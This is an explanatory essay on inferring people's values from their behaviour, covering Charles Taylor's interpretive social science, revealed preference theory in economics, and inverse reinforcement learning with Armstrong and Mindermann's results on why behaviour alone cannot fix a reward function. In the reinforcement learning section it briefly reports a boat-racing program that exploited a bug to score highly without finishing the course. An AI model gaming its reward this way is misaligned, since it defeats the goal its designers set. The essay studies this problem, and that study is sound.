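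Suppose a silent camera records a meeting about irrigation in each place. In both films, people sit in a room for four hours, one man walks out and comes back, and at the end everyone nods. In the company town, the walkout was a threat, and the nodding means that each side got terms it could accept. In the village, the man may have gone out because his objection was holding up the others and he needed time to let go of it. An observer who knew only about bargaining would probably report that he had lost, and might add that he couldn't have cared much about the water, when he cared even more about the village deciding as one.

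Taylor thinks the villagers lack the practice of bargaining as well as the word for it. They don't have the idea of separate parties striking a deal, and that idea is part of what makes an activity bargaining. The heavens, by contrast, are the same for people who have never heard of Newton as for people who have, and only their theories differ.

Taylor takes this point from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished rules that regulate an activity from rules that constitute it. A rule against stealing regulates something people could do anyway. Without rules such as how the queen moves, people could push pieces around a board but could not play chess. Taylor extends the point to practices that have no clear rules. Voting, for example, requires a distinction between a real choice and a forced one. If a society made no such distinction, its people could mark and count pieces of paper, but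 this would not be an election.

Taylor calls the meanings that make these practices possible intersubjective. They differ from values that many individuals happen to share. A survey could record the aims and resentments that the union's negotiators bring to the table, but the idea of negotiation itself must already be common property before anyone can negotiate. Taylor's best evidence that these meanings aren't a sum of individual attitudes is the child who absorbs a foreign society's values at a missionary school. The child may hold the same ideals as people in that society, but at home they remain abstract because no practice there embodies them. Intersubjective meanings don't require agreement either. The young radicals of Taylor's day bitterly rejected the bargaining society, partly because they lived in it and understood it so well.

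He also describes what he calls common meanings, which people hold together and know they hold together. Most people in a society might find the same kind of face beautiful without anyone but market researchers noticing. The survival of a French-speaking nation in Quebec is a common meaning because people there argue about it and constantly refer to it in public life. A survey might show 80 per cent agreement on each without showing this difference, though researchers could detect some of it by asking people what they think their neighbours want.

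An individualist could object that these meanings are still in people's heads. Each negotiator expects the other to treat a walkout as breaking off negotiations, expects the other to expect the same of him, and so on, and perhaps a practice is nothing more than such expectations. The essay doesn't refute this. But nobody could describe those expectations without mentioning negotiation, so an observer can't leave the meanings out even if the individualist is right about where they are.

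Taylor warns that researchers who ignore these meanings will read their own into everyone else. He accuses American political scientists of doing so when they compared countries by how well each performed functions such as "interest aggregation". The term suits a society where groups bargain, but it makes societies that work differently look like poor versions of it.

### Is natural science any different?

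Taylor's critics have attacked the contrast with natural science on which much of the essay seems to rest. Blakely (2013) collects their objections in *Three Political Philosophers Debate Social Science* to answer them. Terry Pinkard argued in 1976 that natural scientists have no brute data either. A physicist who sees a track in a cloud chamber and reports an electron relies on a good deal of theory. If physics is still a science, the lack of brute data can't show that the study of people isn't one. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that theory affects all data and saw no reason to treat the human sciences as special. Harold Kincaid similarly argues that context matters in much good natural science too.

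Blakely replies that Taylor agrees about physics and rests his argument on the claim that people, unlike livers, interpret themselves and may change when they do. Natural scientists also interpret their data, but the people social scientists study have already interpreted themselves.

This seems right as a defence of Taylor's considered view, and the idea of the self-interpreting animal already appears in his 1971 essay. But Pinkard had reason to read the essay as he did, because Taylor writes there that natural science can be said to have met the ideal of verification, which he says the human sciences can't meet. Pinkard's objection defeats that contrast but not the argument from self-interpretation.

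It is less clear how much follows from self-interpretation. Barnes (2004), in *Interpretation in the Arts and the Social Sciences*, accepts that social scientists must interpret people in a way that natural scientists never have to interpret their subjects. But he denies that interpretation therefore dominates their work or prevents them from also using scientific methods, and he thinks his opponents have relied on an outdated and overly rigid picture of what natural scientists do. The town hall example is consistent with his view, since a researcher could carefully interpret the councillors' motives and then count how often each motive led to a vote in favour.

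Choi (2010), in *Political Theory After the Interpretive Turn*, identifies a difficulty within Taylor's position. If people partly make themselves by interpreting themselves, they could gradually become the detached, calculating individuals that Taylor says empiricists wrongly take them to be. Citizens who had long thought of voting as a kind of shopping might end up voting that way. The empiricists' description would then be accurate, and Taylor would need a moral argument that this was a worse way to live.

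### Settling a dispute

Several critics also complain that Taylor confines researchers to the views of the people they study. Daniel Little says the result would be "highly descriptive and not at all explanatory". Blakely answers convincingly that a researcher must understand how people see an action in order to know what needs explaining, but needn't accept their explanation of it. A historian might decide that the defender of free speech voted mainly because he enjoyed annoying the mayor. To dispute his account, she would still have to know that he had cast a vote and what he thought he was defending.

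The charge that nobody can settle disputes between interpretations is harder to answer. Pinkard calls Taylor's position a "fairly straightforward relativism". Michael Martin, who thinks objective interpretation is possible, objects that Taylor leaves no objective way to validate one. Taylor somewhat invites the charge when he writes in the essay that a valid response to "I don't understand" may be "change yourself", since a crank could give him the same response.

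Martin has a good case, because interpretations often have consequences that people can check. Taylor himself asks whether rioters want a hearing, want to redress a humiliation, or are blindly angry. If they want a hearing, an offer of talks should calm at least some of them, but if they feel humiliated, the same offer from the official who insulted them could easily make things worse.

Taylor gives three reasons why exact prediction is impossible in human affairs. Outside events interfere, as they do with the weather. Interpretations can't be measured precisely, and a slight difference between two of them may lead to very different forecasts. Most fundamentally, people define themselves in new ways, so the words needed to describe the future may not exist yet. These are good reasons to distrust long-range forecasts of a society's values. But Taylor concedes that different interpretations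 may lead to different predictions, and a rough prediction may be enough to choose between two interpretations of a riot.

If the offer of talks fails, a supporter of the first reading can still say that the rioters didn't regard it as a real hearing. This may be an excuse or it may be true, and somebody will have to interpret the rioters again to find out. Natural scientists also rescue their theories with extra assumptions, so perhaps interpreting people differs from natural science only in degree.

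Taylor's later answer was to compare rival accounts without demanding proof that either is correct. As Choi explains it, he asks whether moving from one account to the other improves understanding, and he prefers an account that can explain its rival when the rival can't explain it. Ruth Abbey and Nicholas Smith think this makes objectivity possible in an interpretive science, and *Returning to the Interpretive Turn* (2013) endorses their readings of Taylor.

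Such comparisons can settle some disputes. If one historian says the councillor voted from conviction and another finds that the sect paid off his mortgage, the second can also explain why he talked so much about conviction, while the first can't explain the payment. But ambitious theories can usually explain why people hold rival views. Marxists can explain why liberals believe in bargaining, liberals can explain why people become Marxists, and each side will think it has passed the test. Taylor had already noticed this problem in 1971, when he remarked that such an argument carries weight only with those in the better position.

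### What an outsider can learn

The essay makes a strong case against describing people in terms stripped of meaning. In those terms, a complete record of hands, papers and people leaving rooms would not describe what anyone valued. But an observer who starts with such a record may get beyond it, since every child starts with sights and sounds and eventually learns what an insult is. Taylor says that people are "in on" these meanings because they grow up among them. He also says that outsiders can catch on by getting into another way of life, "if only in imagination", and his own knowledge of the Japanese village came from a history book.

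Researchers have taken the essay as encouragement to observe people directly. Yanow found in it a justification for her fieldwork in organisations, where she had noted who sat where and who did not speak to whom, then tried to work out what this meant to the people there. This is still observation, but the observer has spent enough time in the place to know what a silence might mean. How well an outsider can understand a community's moral words this way is a separate question.

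Outsiders sometimes even have an advantage. During the Reformation, Catholics and Puritans had mainly words of condemnation for each other, such as "heretic" and "idolater". Taylor thinks that later scholars can describe both faiths as ways of relating to the sacred. Hardly anyone on either side could have used this general concept at the time, and scholars owe it partly to the study of other religions and partly to their own detachment.

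The argument also gives less support than one might expect to the view that people must state their values themselves. If shared meanings are in the practice, participants may never have put them into words, and Taylor allows that they may be unaware of some of the distinctions they draw. A union official who has negotiated for thirty years might be unable to say what negotiation assumes about the people who do it, while a visitor from a village that decides everything by consensus might soon notice.

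## A shopper's purchases: preferences read from choices

A shop receipt is the sort of record Taylor's opponents wanted. Nobody has to interpret it to see that a customer paid 10 for two loaves and four fish. It also improves on the council's minutes by listing prices, from which a reader can work out what else the customer could have bought with the money.

Paul Samuelson built a theory on shoppers' choices in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by supposing that each consumer ranks the things she might buy, and they represented the ranking with numbers called utility. Beck (2024) suggests in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson was bothered mainly because hardly anyone thought utility could be measured. He wanted to drop utility and preference from the theory of demand and derive the same results from what people observably buy. If a woman buys one basket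 of goods when she could have afforded another, economists now say she has revealed a preference for the one she bought.

### The weak axiom

A shopper's purchases are informative about her preferences only if they are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the minimum requirement. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A.

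In symbols, let x₁ be the basket she buys in week one and p₁ the prices that week, so that p₁·x₁ is what she spends. Let x₂ and p₂ be the same for week two. If x₁ and x₂ are different baskets, the axiom requires that

if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂.

Now take a household that spends 10 a week on bread and fish.

| | Cost of 2 bread, 4 fish | Cost of 4 bread, 2 fish | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
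| Week one (bread 1, fish 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 bread, 4 fish |
| Week two (bread 2, fish 1) | 8 | 10 | 4 bread, 2 fish |

In week one, the household bought the basket with more fish when it could have bought the one with more bread and had 2 left over, so it revealed a preference for the fish basket. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, it should buy the bread basket in week two only if the fish basket costs more than the 10 it spends. It bought the bread basket even though the fish basket cost 8, which violates the axiom. Oddly, it bought more of whichever food was more expensive.

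The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time. In a shop with more than two goods, someone could pass every comparison and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out these longer cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that economists still use to test purchase data. Under this theorem, a dataset can be thought of as coming from a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it has no revealed preference cycle containing a strict relation (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A relation is strict when the rejected basket cost less than the shopper spent. The household's two purchases form a cycle of this kind, so no such function fits them.

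When purchases pass, an economist can fit a utility function to them and use it to predict what the shopper will buy at new prices. But the theorem guarantees only that some ranking fits the purchases, not that the shopper has one in mind when she shops.

### Fast days

Suppose a neighbour mentions that the household eats a fish on every fast day, and that week one had four. The purchases then make sense, because two fish would have been too few in week one but were plenty in week two.

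If an economist could see what someone would choose from every possible menu, and those choices satisfied the weak axiom, the revealed preferences would form a complete and transitive ranking, and that ranking would account for the choices. (Receipts cover only a few menus, so the purchases can satisfy the axiom and still contain longer cycles.) *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone 2023) points out that when the axiom fails, it is unclear which of these two properties has failed. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) raises a more practical difficulty. People like variety, so a single purchase is a poor unit to test, but over a longer period it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. An economist with only the receipts would have to conclude, wrongly, that the household was muddled or had changed its tastes within a week.

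She could repair the theory by treating fish on a fast day and fish on an ordinary day as different goods. This is reasonable, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description of the options include "everything that matters to the agent". But if she can redescribe goods as she likes, she can make any record of purchases fit the theory. If fish in week one and fish in week two also counted as different goods, no household could fail the test, and no purchase would help to predict the next one. She needs a reason to distinguish fast days but not, say, rainy days, and here it came from a neighbour who knew the family.

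### The last apple

Sen (1993) later generalized this point in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. He argues that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

His best-known example is a dinner guest, whom Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss at length. The fruit basket contains one apple. The guest can take nothing (x) or take the apple (y), and she takes nothing. Had there been a second apple (z), she would have taken one. If C stands for what she chooses from a menu, then

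C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

This breaks what economists call condition α, which says that an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. The rule usually looks like common sense. If the tallest girl in the school is in Year 9, she must be the tallest girl in Year 9. The guest chose y from three options, so by condition α she should have chosen it from two. She also violates the weak axiom, because she could have taken either the apple or nothing on both occasions, but took the apple on only one.

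But there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. She likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one, and she acts on both attitudes each time. Taking y leaves none for anybody else when the basket holds one apple, but not when it holds two. Choosing y is therefore a different act in each case, even though the apple is the same.

A menu can also give people information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine changes the guest's idea of the kind of home they would be visiting.

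Bossert and Suzumura show that the theory can accommodate the guest's choices. They add a list of choices that a norm forbids. Here the only entry is taking the apple (y) when the only alternative is nothing (x). A person's choice then has to be at least as good as only the permitted options. The guest's behaviour now fits a simple ranking in which an apple is better than nothing.

Bossert and Suzumura's method works for any norm, but somebody has to supply the norm. If economists could make norms up, they could explain any choice by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person didn't take. So the method seems to confirm Sen's point, and Bossert and Suzumura present it as compatible with his criticism.

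The economist's choice of repair also matters. If she redescribes the goods, she will say the household prefers fish on fast days. If she adds a norm, she can say it would rather have had the bread but kept the rule. These are quite different facts about a family, but the receipts are the same either way.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen had been making related complaints for twenty years. In *Rational Fools*, he says his earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), showed that the revealed preference approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because choices aren't the only evidence of what people prefer, and an economist could ask the household about the fish. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

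Sen also objects to a trick of definition. If people prefer whatever they choose, and utility is just a number representing those preferences, then anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise her own utility, even "a raving altruist". This is circular, because economists explain behaviour by preferences they have defined from that behaviour. Sen concedes that the theory isn't empty, since people's choices could be inconsistent. He adds that others also treat choice as the test of an attitude. For example, his English literature examination in Calcutta asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which of them they would choose.

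Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment to show what the definition hides. In his example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), you hear that other people are being tortured. If hearing this makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

A shopper might buy fish out of either sympathy or commitment. Suppose Anna's grandmother is devout. Anna isn't, but she buys fish out of sympathy, because seeing her grandmother upset would spoil her own week. Anna's father has also lost his faith, he dislikes fish, and nobody would mind if he ate sausages. But he keeps the fast because he promised his late wife that he would. He acts from commitment, because he chooses something he expects to leave him worse off than another available option.

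Sen calls actions based on sympathy egoistic, since Anna is partly looking after her own peace of mind, but he doesn't mean that she is selfish in the ordinary sense. Peacock (2019, *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*) thinks many readers have oversimplified the concept, and finds that altruism can go with either sympathy or commitment.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can avoid the trouble by using "preference" to mean a person's ranking of the options after considering everything she thinks relevant. In this sense, Anna's father does prefer the fish once his promise is taken into account, and nobody who acts deliberately chooses against their preferences. This usage is sensible for economists, but it makes a preference even less informative about values, because it combines the father's tastes and his promise in one ranking.

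In *Rational Fools*, Sen complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he says, "must be a bit of a fool". He proposes replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of rankings. Anna's father has one ranking by taste, with sausages at the top, and another based on keeping his promise. He might also judge it better to live by the promise, which would be a strong evaluation in Taylor's sense. An economist could learn about the ranking he acts on from his shopping, but it would be much easier to learn about the others by talking to him.

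### What the shopper believed

Hausman's objection to revealed preference is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam chooses at the next meal.

The household could make a similar mistake. Suppose it misread the calendar and the fast days were really in week two. An economist with an accurate calendar would find its purchases even more baffling than before, because it bought the extra fish in the ordinary week and the extra bread during the fast. She could clear this up by finding out which week the household thought it was. But to infer that from the shopping, she would have to assume that the household wanted to keep the fast, which is a claim about its preferences.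 This is a small version of the circle Taylor described, in which one interpretation depends on another.

People also have preferences about things they can't choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* mentions a man called Marty who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. He might give money to a relief fund, which would be some evidence of how he feels, but he can't choose whether a hurricane strikes.

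### Describing choices and nothing more

Defenders of the theory reply that it never had to do what these critics expect of it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known statement of this view in 2008, when they argued for what they called mindless economics. They hold that economic models are about choices, so discoveries about what goes on in people's heads can't refute the models. In such a model, a preference is just a concise description of what someone would choose. As Beck notes, an economist who holds this view can still mean something about her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, since she uses the word differently at work.

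The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) sets out a more careful version. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for such a description. It has to fit what the person believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. It also has to include any feature that affects the person's choices, meaning that they would sometimes choose differently if they believed the feature were absent. So an economist may write "fish on what the household takes to be a fast day" without asking whether the household chooses it out of faith, out of habit or to please a grandmother. In Thoma's view, leaving motives out lets the theory apply to people who decide in very different ways, without depending on any particular psychological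 theory being right.

Beck objects that Thoma has reintroduced motives under another name, because if a feature changes what someone chooses, the obvious explanation is that her preferences are sensitive to it. This objection seems only half right. By comparing enough weeks, an economist could discover that fast days affect what a shopper buys without knowing why.

Beck has a stronger argument about prediction. It uses Thoma's own example of a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An observer who has seen her only on days without meetings could fit a ranking that always puts coffee above tea. That ranking would match every choice so far but wrongly predict coffee before the first meeting. Someone who knew that she drinks coffee for the taste and worries about her nerves might have predicted the change.

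Another complaint is that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is only a pattern of choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by unifying many facts, without identifying a cause. This is fairly persuasive for large sets of data. Saying the household bought fish because it prefers fish explains very little, but we learn something about three years of receipts if a single ranking fits them.

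The defence therefore largely succeeds as an account of how economists forecast demand. But an economist who accepts it needs a further argument to treat the same preferences as a measure of how well off people are. If a subsidy makes fish cheaper and Anna's father buys more of it, a model of his choices will put him higher on his preference ranking, but it won't show whether he is enjoying his dinner or whether the fast is worth keeping.

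### How far receipts can go

Purchases are still good evidence of what people will give up. In week one, the household gave up two loaves for each fish it bought. If a family says that the fast is the centre of its religious life but switches to sausages when the price of fish rises by a tenth, its receipts are evidence against that claim, provided it could afford the difference. Answers to questions also have weaknesses. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. They also report that companies which recommend songs or videos have widely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because these systems predicted users' behaviour less well.

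Companies that infer people's preferences from their choices also influence those choices. Franklin and colleagues warn that recommendations change what people do, and that behaviour in turn changes preferences. A viewing history may therefore partly record what the company chose to show. Shopkeepers also influence choices, though more mildly, when they put chocolate next to the till. The same problem could affect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

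More purchases can also help separate motives. If Anna eats sausages whenever she travels and her father keeps buying fish in a city where nobody knows him, it becomes less likely that he buys it only to keep the peace at home. But he might be acting out of fear of God, or be so used to fish on fast days that he no longer thinks about it. Each explanation suggests further situations in which to observe him, but somebody has to think of the explanation first, and receipts are more useful for ruling out explanations than for finding them.

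The method can also compare only things a shopper could afford. With 6 to spend in week one instead of 10, the household could not have bought four fish. It might have bought six loaves instead, and an economist reading the receipt would have found no sign of the fast, however much the family minded breaking it.

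## A machine watching a person: inferring goals from actions

Computer scientists have tried to infer people's goals from longer stretches of behaviour than a single shopping trip, such as a drive across a city, where each turn makes sense only because of where it leads. They call this inverse reinforcement learning. They face much the same problem as economists who study revealed preference, but they have to write down every assumption that takes them from actions to goals, because a computer does only what its program specifies.

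Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A programmer describes a task as a set of states (situations the program can be in), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The programmer also supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The program then searches by trial and error for a policy, a rule for what to do in every state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones.

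The reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One for cleaning a table is much harder to write, and a plausible guess can go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

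Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published application. Engineers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

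### Cake on four evenings out of five

Suppose a household robot watches a woman called Ruth choose her dessert. There is always cake and fruit on the table, and she takes cake on 80 per cent of evenings. If the robot's designers assumed that she always takes whichever dessert has the higher reward, they couldn't explain the other 20 per cent. They usually assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that better options are more likely but not certain:

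P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never picks the worse one. With two desserts, dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β × (R(cake) − R(fruit))) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4,

so β × (R(cake) − R(fruit)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Watching Ruth for another ten years would give a more exact figure than 80 per cent, but it would still fix only this product. Very different women could have produced it:

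| | β | R(cake) − R(fruit) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild liking for cake | 2.77 | 0.5 |
| Careless, with a strong liking for cake | 0.35 | 4 |
| Likes fruit better, but reliably acts against her own goals | −1.39 | −1 |

The difference between the careful woman and the careless one may not matter much. Rewards have no natural unit, and the robot should serve cake to both, though it might need to know how strongly Ruth likes cake if her husband wanted the last slice. But if β is negative, the robot should serve fruit. A negative β is less perverse than it sounds, because a woman who sincerely wants to eat less sugar and gives in on four evenings out of five comes close to having one.

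Even someone who rules out negative values of β has to decide what the noise is. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists reach the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons an observer can't see. Perhaps Ruth takes fruit after a heavy lunch, for example. Other researchers treat the noise as error. If they are right, a robot that serves cake every evening will correct Ruth's mistakes, but if the economists are right, it will serve her the wrong thing one evening in five.

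### Watching her in different surroundings

Actions with later consequences create another ambiguity. Suppose Ruth walks through the hall to the kitchen every evening and eats cake there. The obvious explanation is that she wants the cake, but one can construct endless others. Give each room any number h. Then change the reward for every move by adding the number of the room it leads to, discounted because she gets there later, and subtracting the number of the room she leaves:

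new reward = old reward + γ × (expected h of the next room) − h of this room,

where γ is the discount. Over a whole evening, these additions and subtractions cancel out, leaving only the number of the room she started in, which is the same whatever she does. The new reward function therefore recommends exactly the same behaviour as the old one.

According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies the rewards of actions only up to this ambiguity, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, where the rewards for actions the person never takes are also undetermined.

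The ambiguity can matter in practice because reward functions that predict the same actions now may predict different ones later. The additions cancel only if actions still have the same results. If builders move the kitchen door, two reward functions that fit all of Ruth's past actions could predict different routes.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by adding a premise. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of exactly zero and measured all other rewards against it. If such a premise is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Researchers can also observe the same person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the two environments work differently enough, this identifies her rewards up to a constant.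 This supports the defender of outside specification, who said that observing the hospice worker in enough circumstances would distinguish between the four accounts of her. But Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how a person turns rewards into actions.

### When nobody knows how she decides

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner would always produce the best policy. Ruth's planner includes her impulsiveness, forgetfulness and every other way she fails to get what she wants. The observer sees only her policy π and has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

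They also give the observer perfect knowledge of Ruth's policy, including what she would do in situations that will never arise. No real observer has this knowledge, and an observer that had it would gain nothing by watching her for longer or in more places.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. They call this proof trivial, but the theorem means that Ruth's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

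One might object that a planner which ignores the person's wants is a cheat. It is, but an observer needs some grounds for rejecting it. Suppose Ruth takes cake from Monday to Saturday and fruit on Sunday. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy, and applied to Ruth they come out like this:

- **(p_π, 0):** Ruth wants nothing. Every action has a reward of zero, and her planner produces her usual habits regardless.
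- **(p_g, R_π):** Ruth wants exactly what she does. In each state her actual choice has a reward of 1 and anything else has 0, and her planner greedily takes the highest reward on offer.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** Ruth wants to do anything except what she does. Her actual choice has a reward of −1 and anything else has 0, and her planner always takes the lowest.

A robot that believed a person wanted nothing would have no reason to help her. If it believed she intended everything she did, it would see no mistakes to correct, even when she locked herself out. If it believed she wanted the opposite of everything she did, it would obstruct her all day.

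### Why simple explanations don't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Running the planner on the reward function gives Ruth's policy, so no pair that explains her behaviour can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But each degenerate pair adds only a line or two to that program, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be.

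An accurate account of Ruth would probably be longer. It might include her sweet tooth, how much she overestimates her enjoyment of a third slice, and how much more she eats in company. Armstrong and Mindermann point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. They can only conjecture that the accurate pair is more complex, and part of their evidence is that thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple one. Even if the conjecture is wrong, an accurate pair could be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs.

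Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the accurate account of Ruth, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs. So an observer can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants her children to be safe or to come to harm.

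The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone could invent a language in which the accurate account was the shortest. But they would need to know the accurate account first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

Occam's razor has worked better in physics, where two theories that fit the existing data usually predict different results for some future measurement, which can show that the simpler theory is wrong. These accounts of Ruth all predict the same actions for the rest of her life, so watching her can't show that the simplest one is wrong.

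### Half the worst mistake

The robot still has to pursue some goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly it might do by its regret, which is how much less its policy achieves than the best possible policy would, judged by Ruth's true reward function. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved that for any policy there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

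The dessert example shows where the half comes from. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to serve something worth −1 when something worth 1 was available, which is a regret of 2. A robot that always serves cake risks that mistake. If it tosses a coin every evening to choose between cake and fruit, its average reward will be 0 whether Ruth loves cake and hates fruit or the other way round, so its regret is 1. No other rule guarantees a lower regret in both cases, and the robot can follow this one without watching her.

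This worst-case bound doesn't mean that Ruth probably hates cake in secret. Anyone willing to assume that she probably doesn't can easily do better than a coin flip. But they can't have learned that assumption from her behaviour, which would be the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, Ruth's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". What Ruth wants is arguably also a fact, about her mind, so the comparison works better for her planner. Calling the third slice a mistake requires a standard, and a complete list of her actions doesn't include one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises that supply this standard "normative assumptions".

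Their theorem covers only behaviour, so other evidence might still help. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show which is true, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" actually represented that chance. The variables in a human brain are unlabelled, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what they meant, and would then be supporting one interpretation with another, as in Taylor's circle.

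### Writing down how people go wrong

A natural response is to describe the mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

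In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model can also allow for other explanations, such as Beth heading for a noodle bar she didn't know was closed.

Evans and colleagues then gave their model the choices of someone who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. That is rather weak support, because with a margin of error of 7 points the judges may have been evenly split. Still, the example shows that what someone chooses most often needn't be what she values most.

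The model succeeds because its designers decided which mistakes to include. For example, its measure of reliability cannot fall below zero, which rules out a person who systematically acts against her own goals. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that learning preferences requires built-in assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour. Their work is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows how much an observer can learn once somebody has supplied those assumptions.

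### Borrowing the premises from people

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Everyone at the table may see that Ruth will regret the third slice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Designers could try to find those assumptions and give them to machines. Philosophers of language have long relied on one of them, the principle of charity.

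*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples: a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that isn't a good thing; moral values matter more than tastes; a person would want to lose her unconscious prejudices. The point about the shouting man seems too obvious to state, while the one about morals and tastes is a substantial ethical claim. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

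People don't always agree, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats rationality itself as a norm that varies between cultures. If this is right, a machine that takes its idea of a mistake from human agreement has to take it from a particular group. Ruth may not belong to that group, and it isn't obvious why its members should decide which of her choices count as mistakes.

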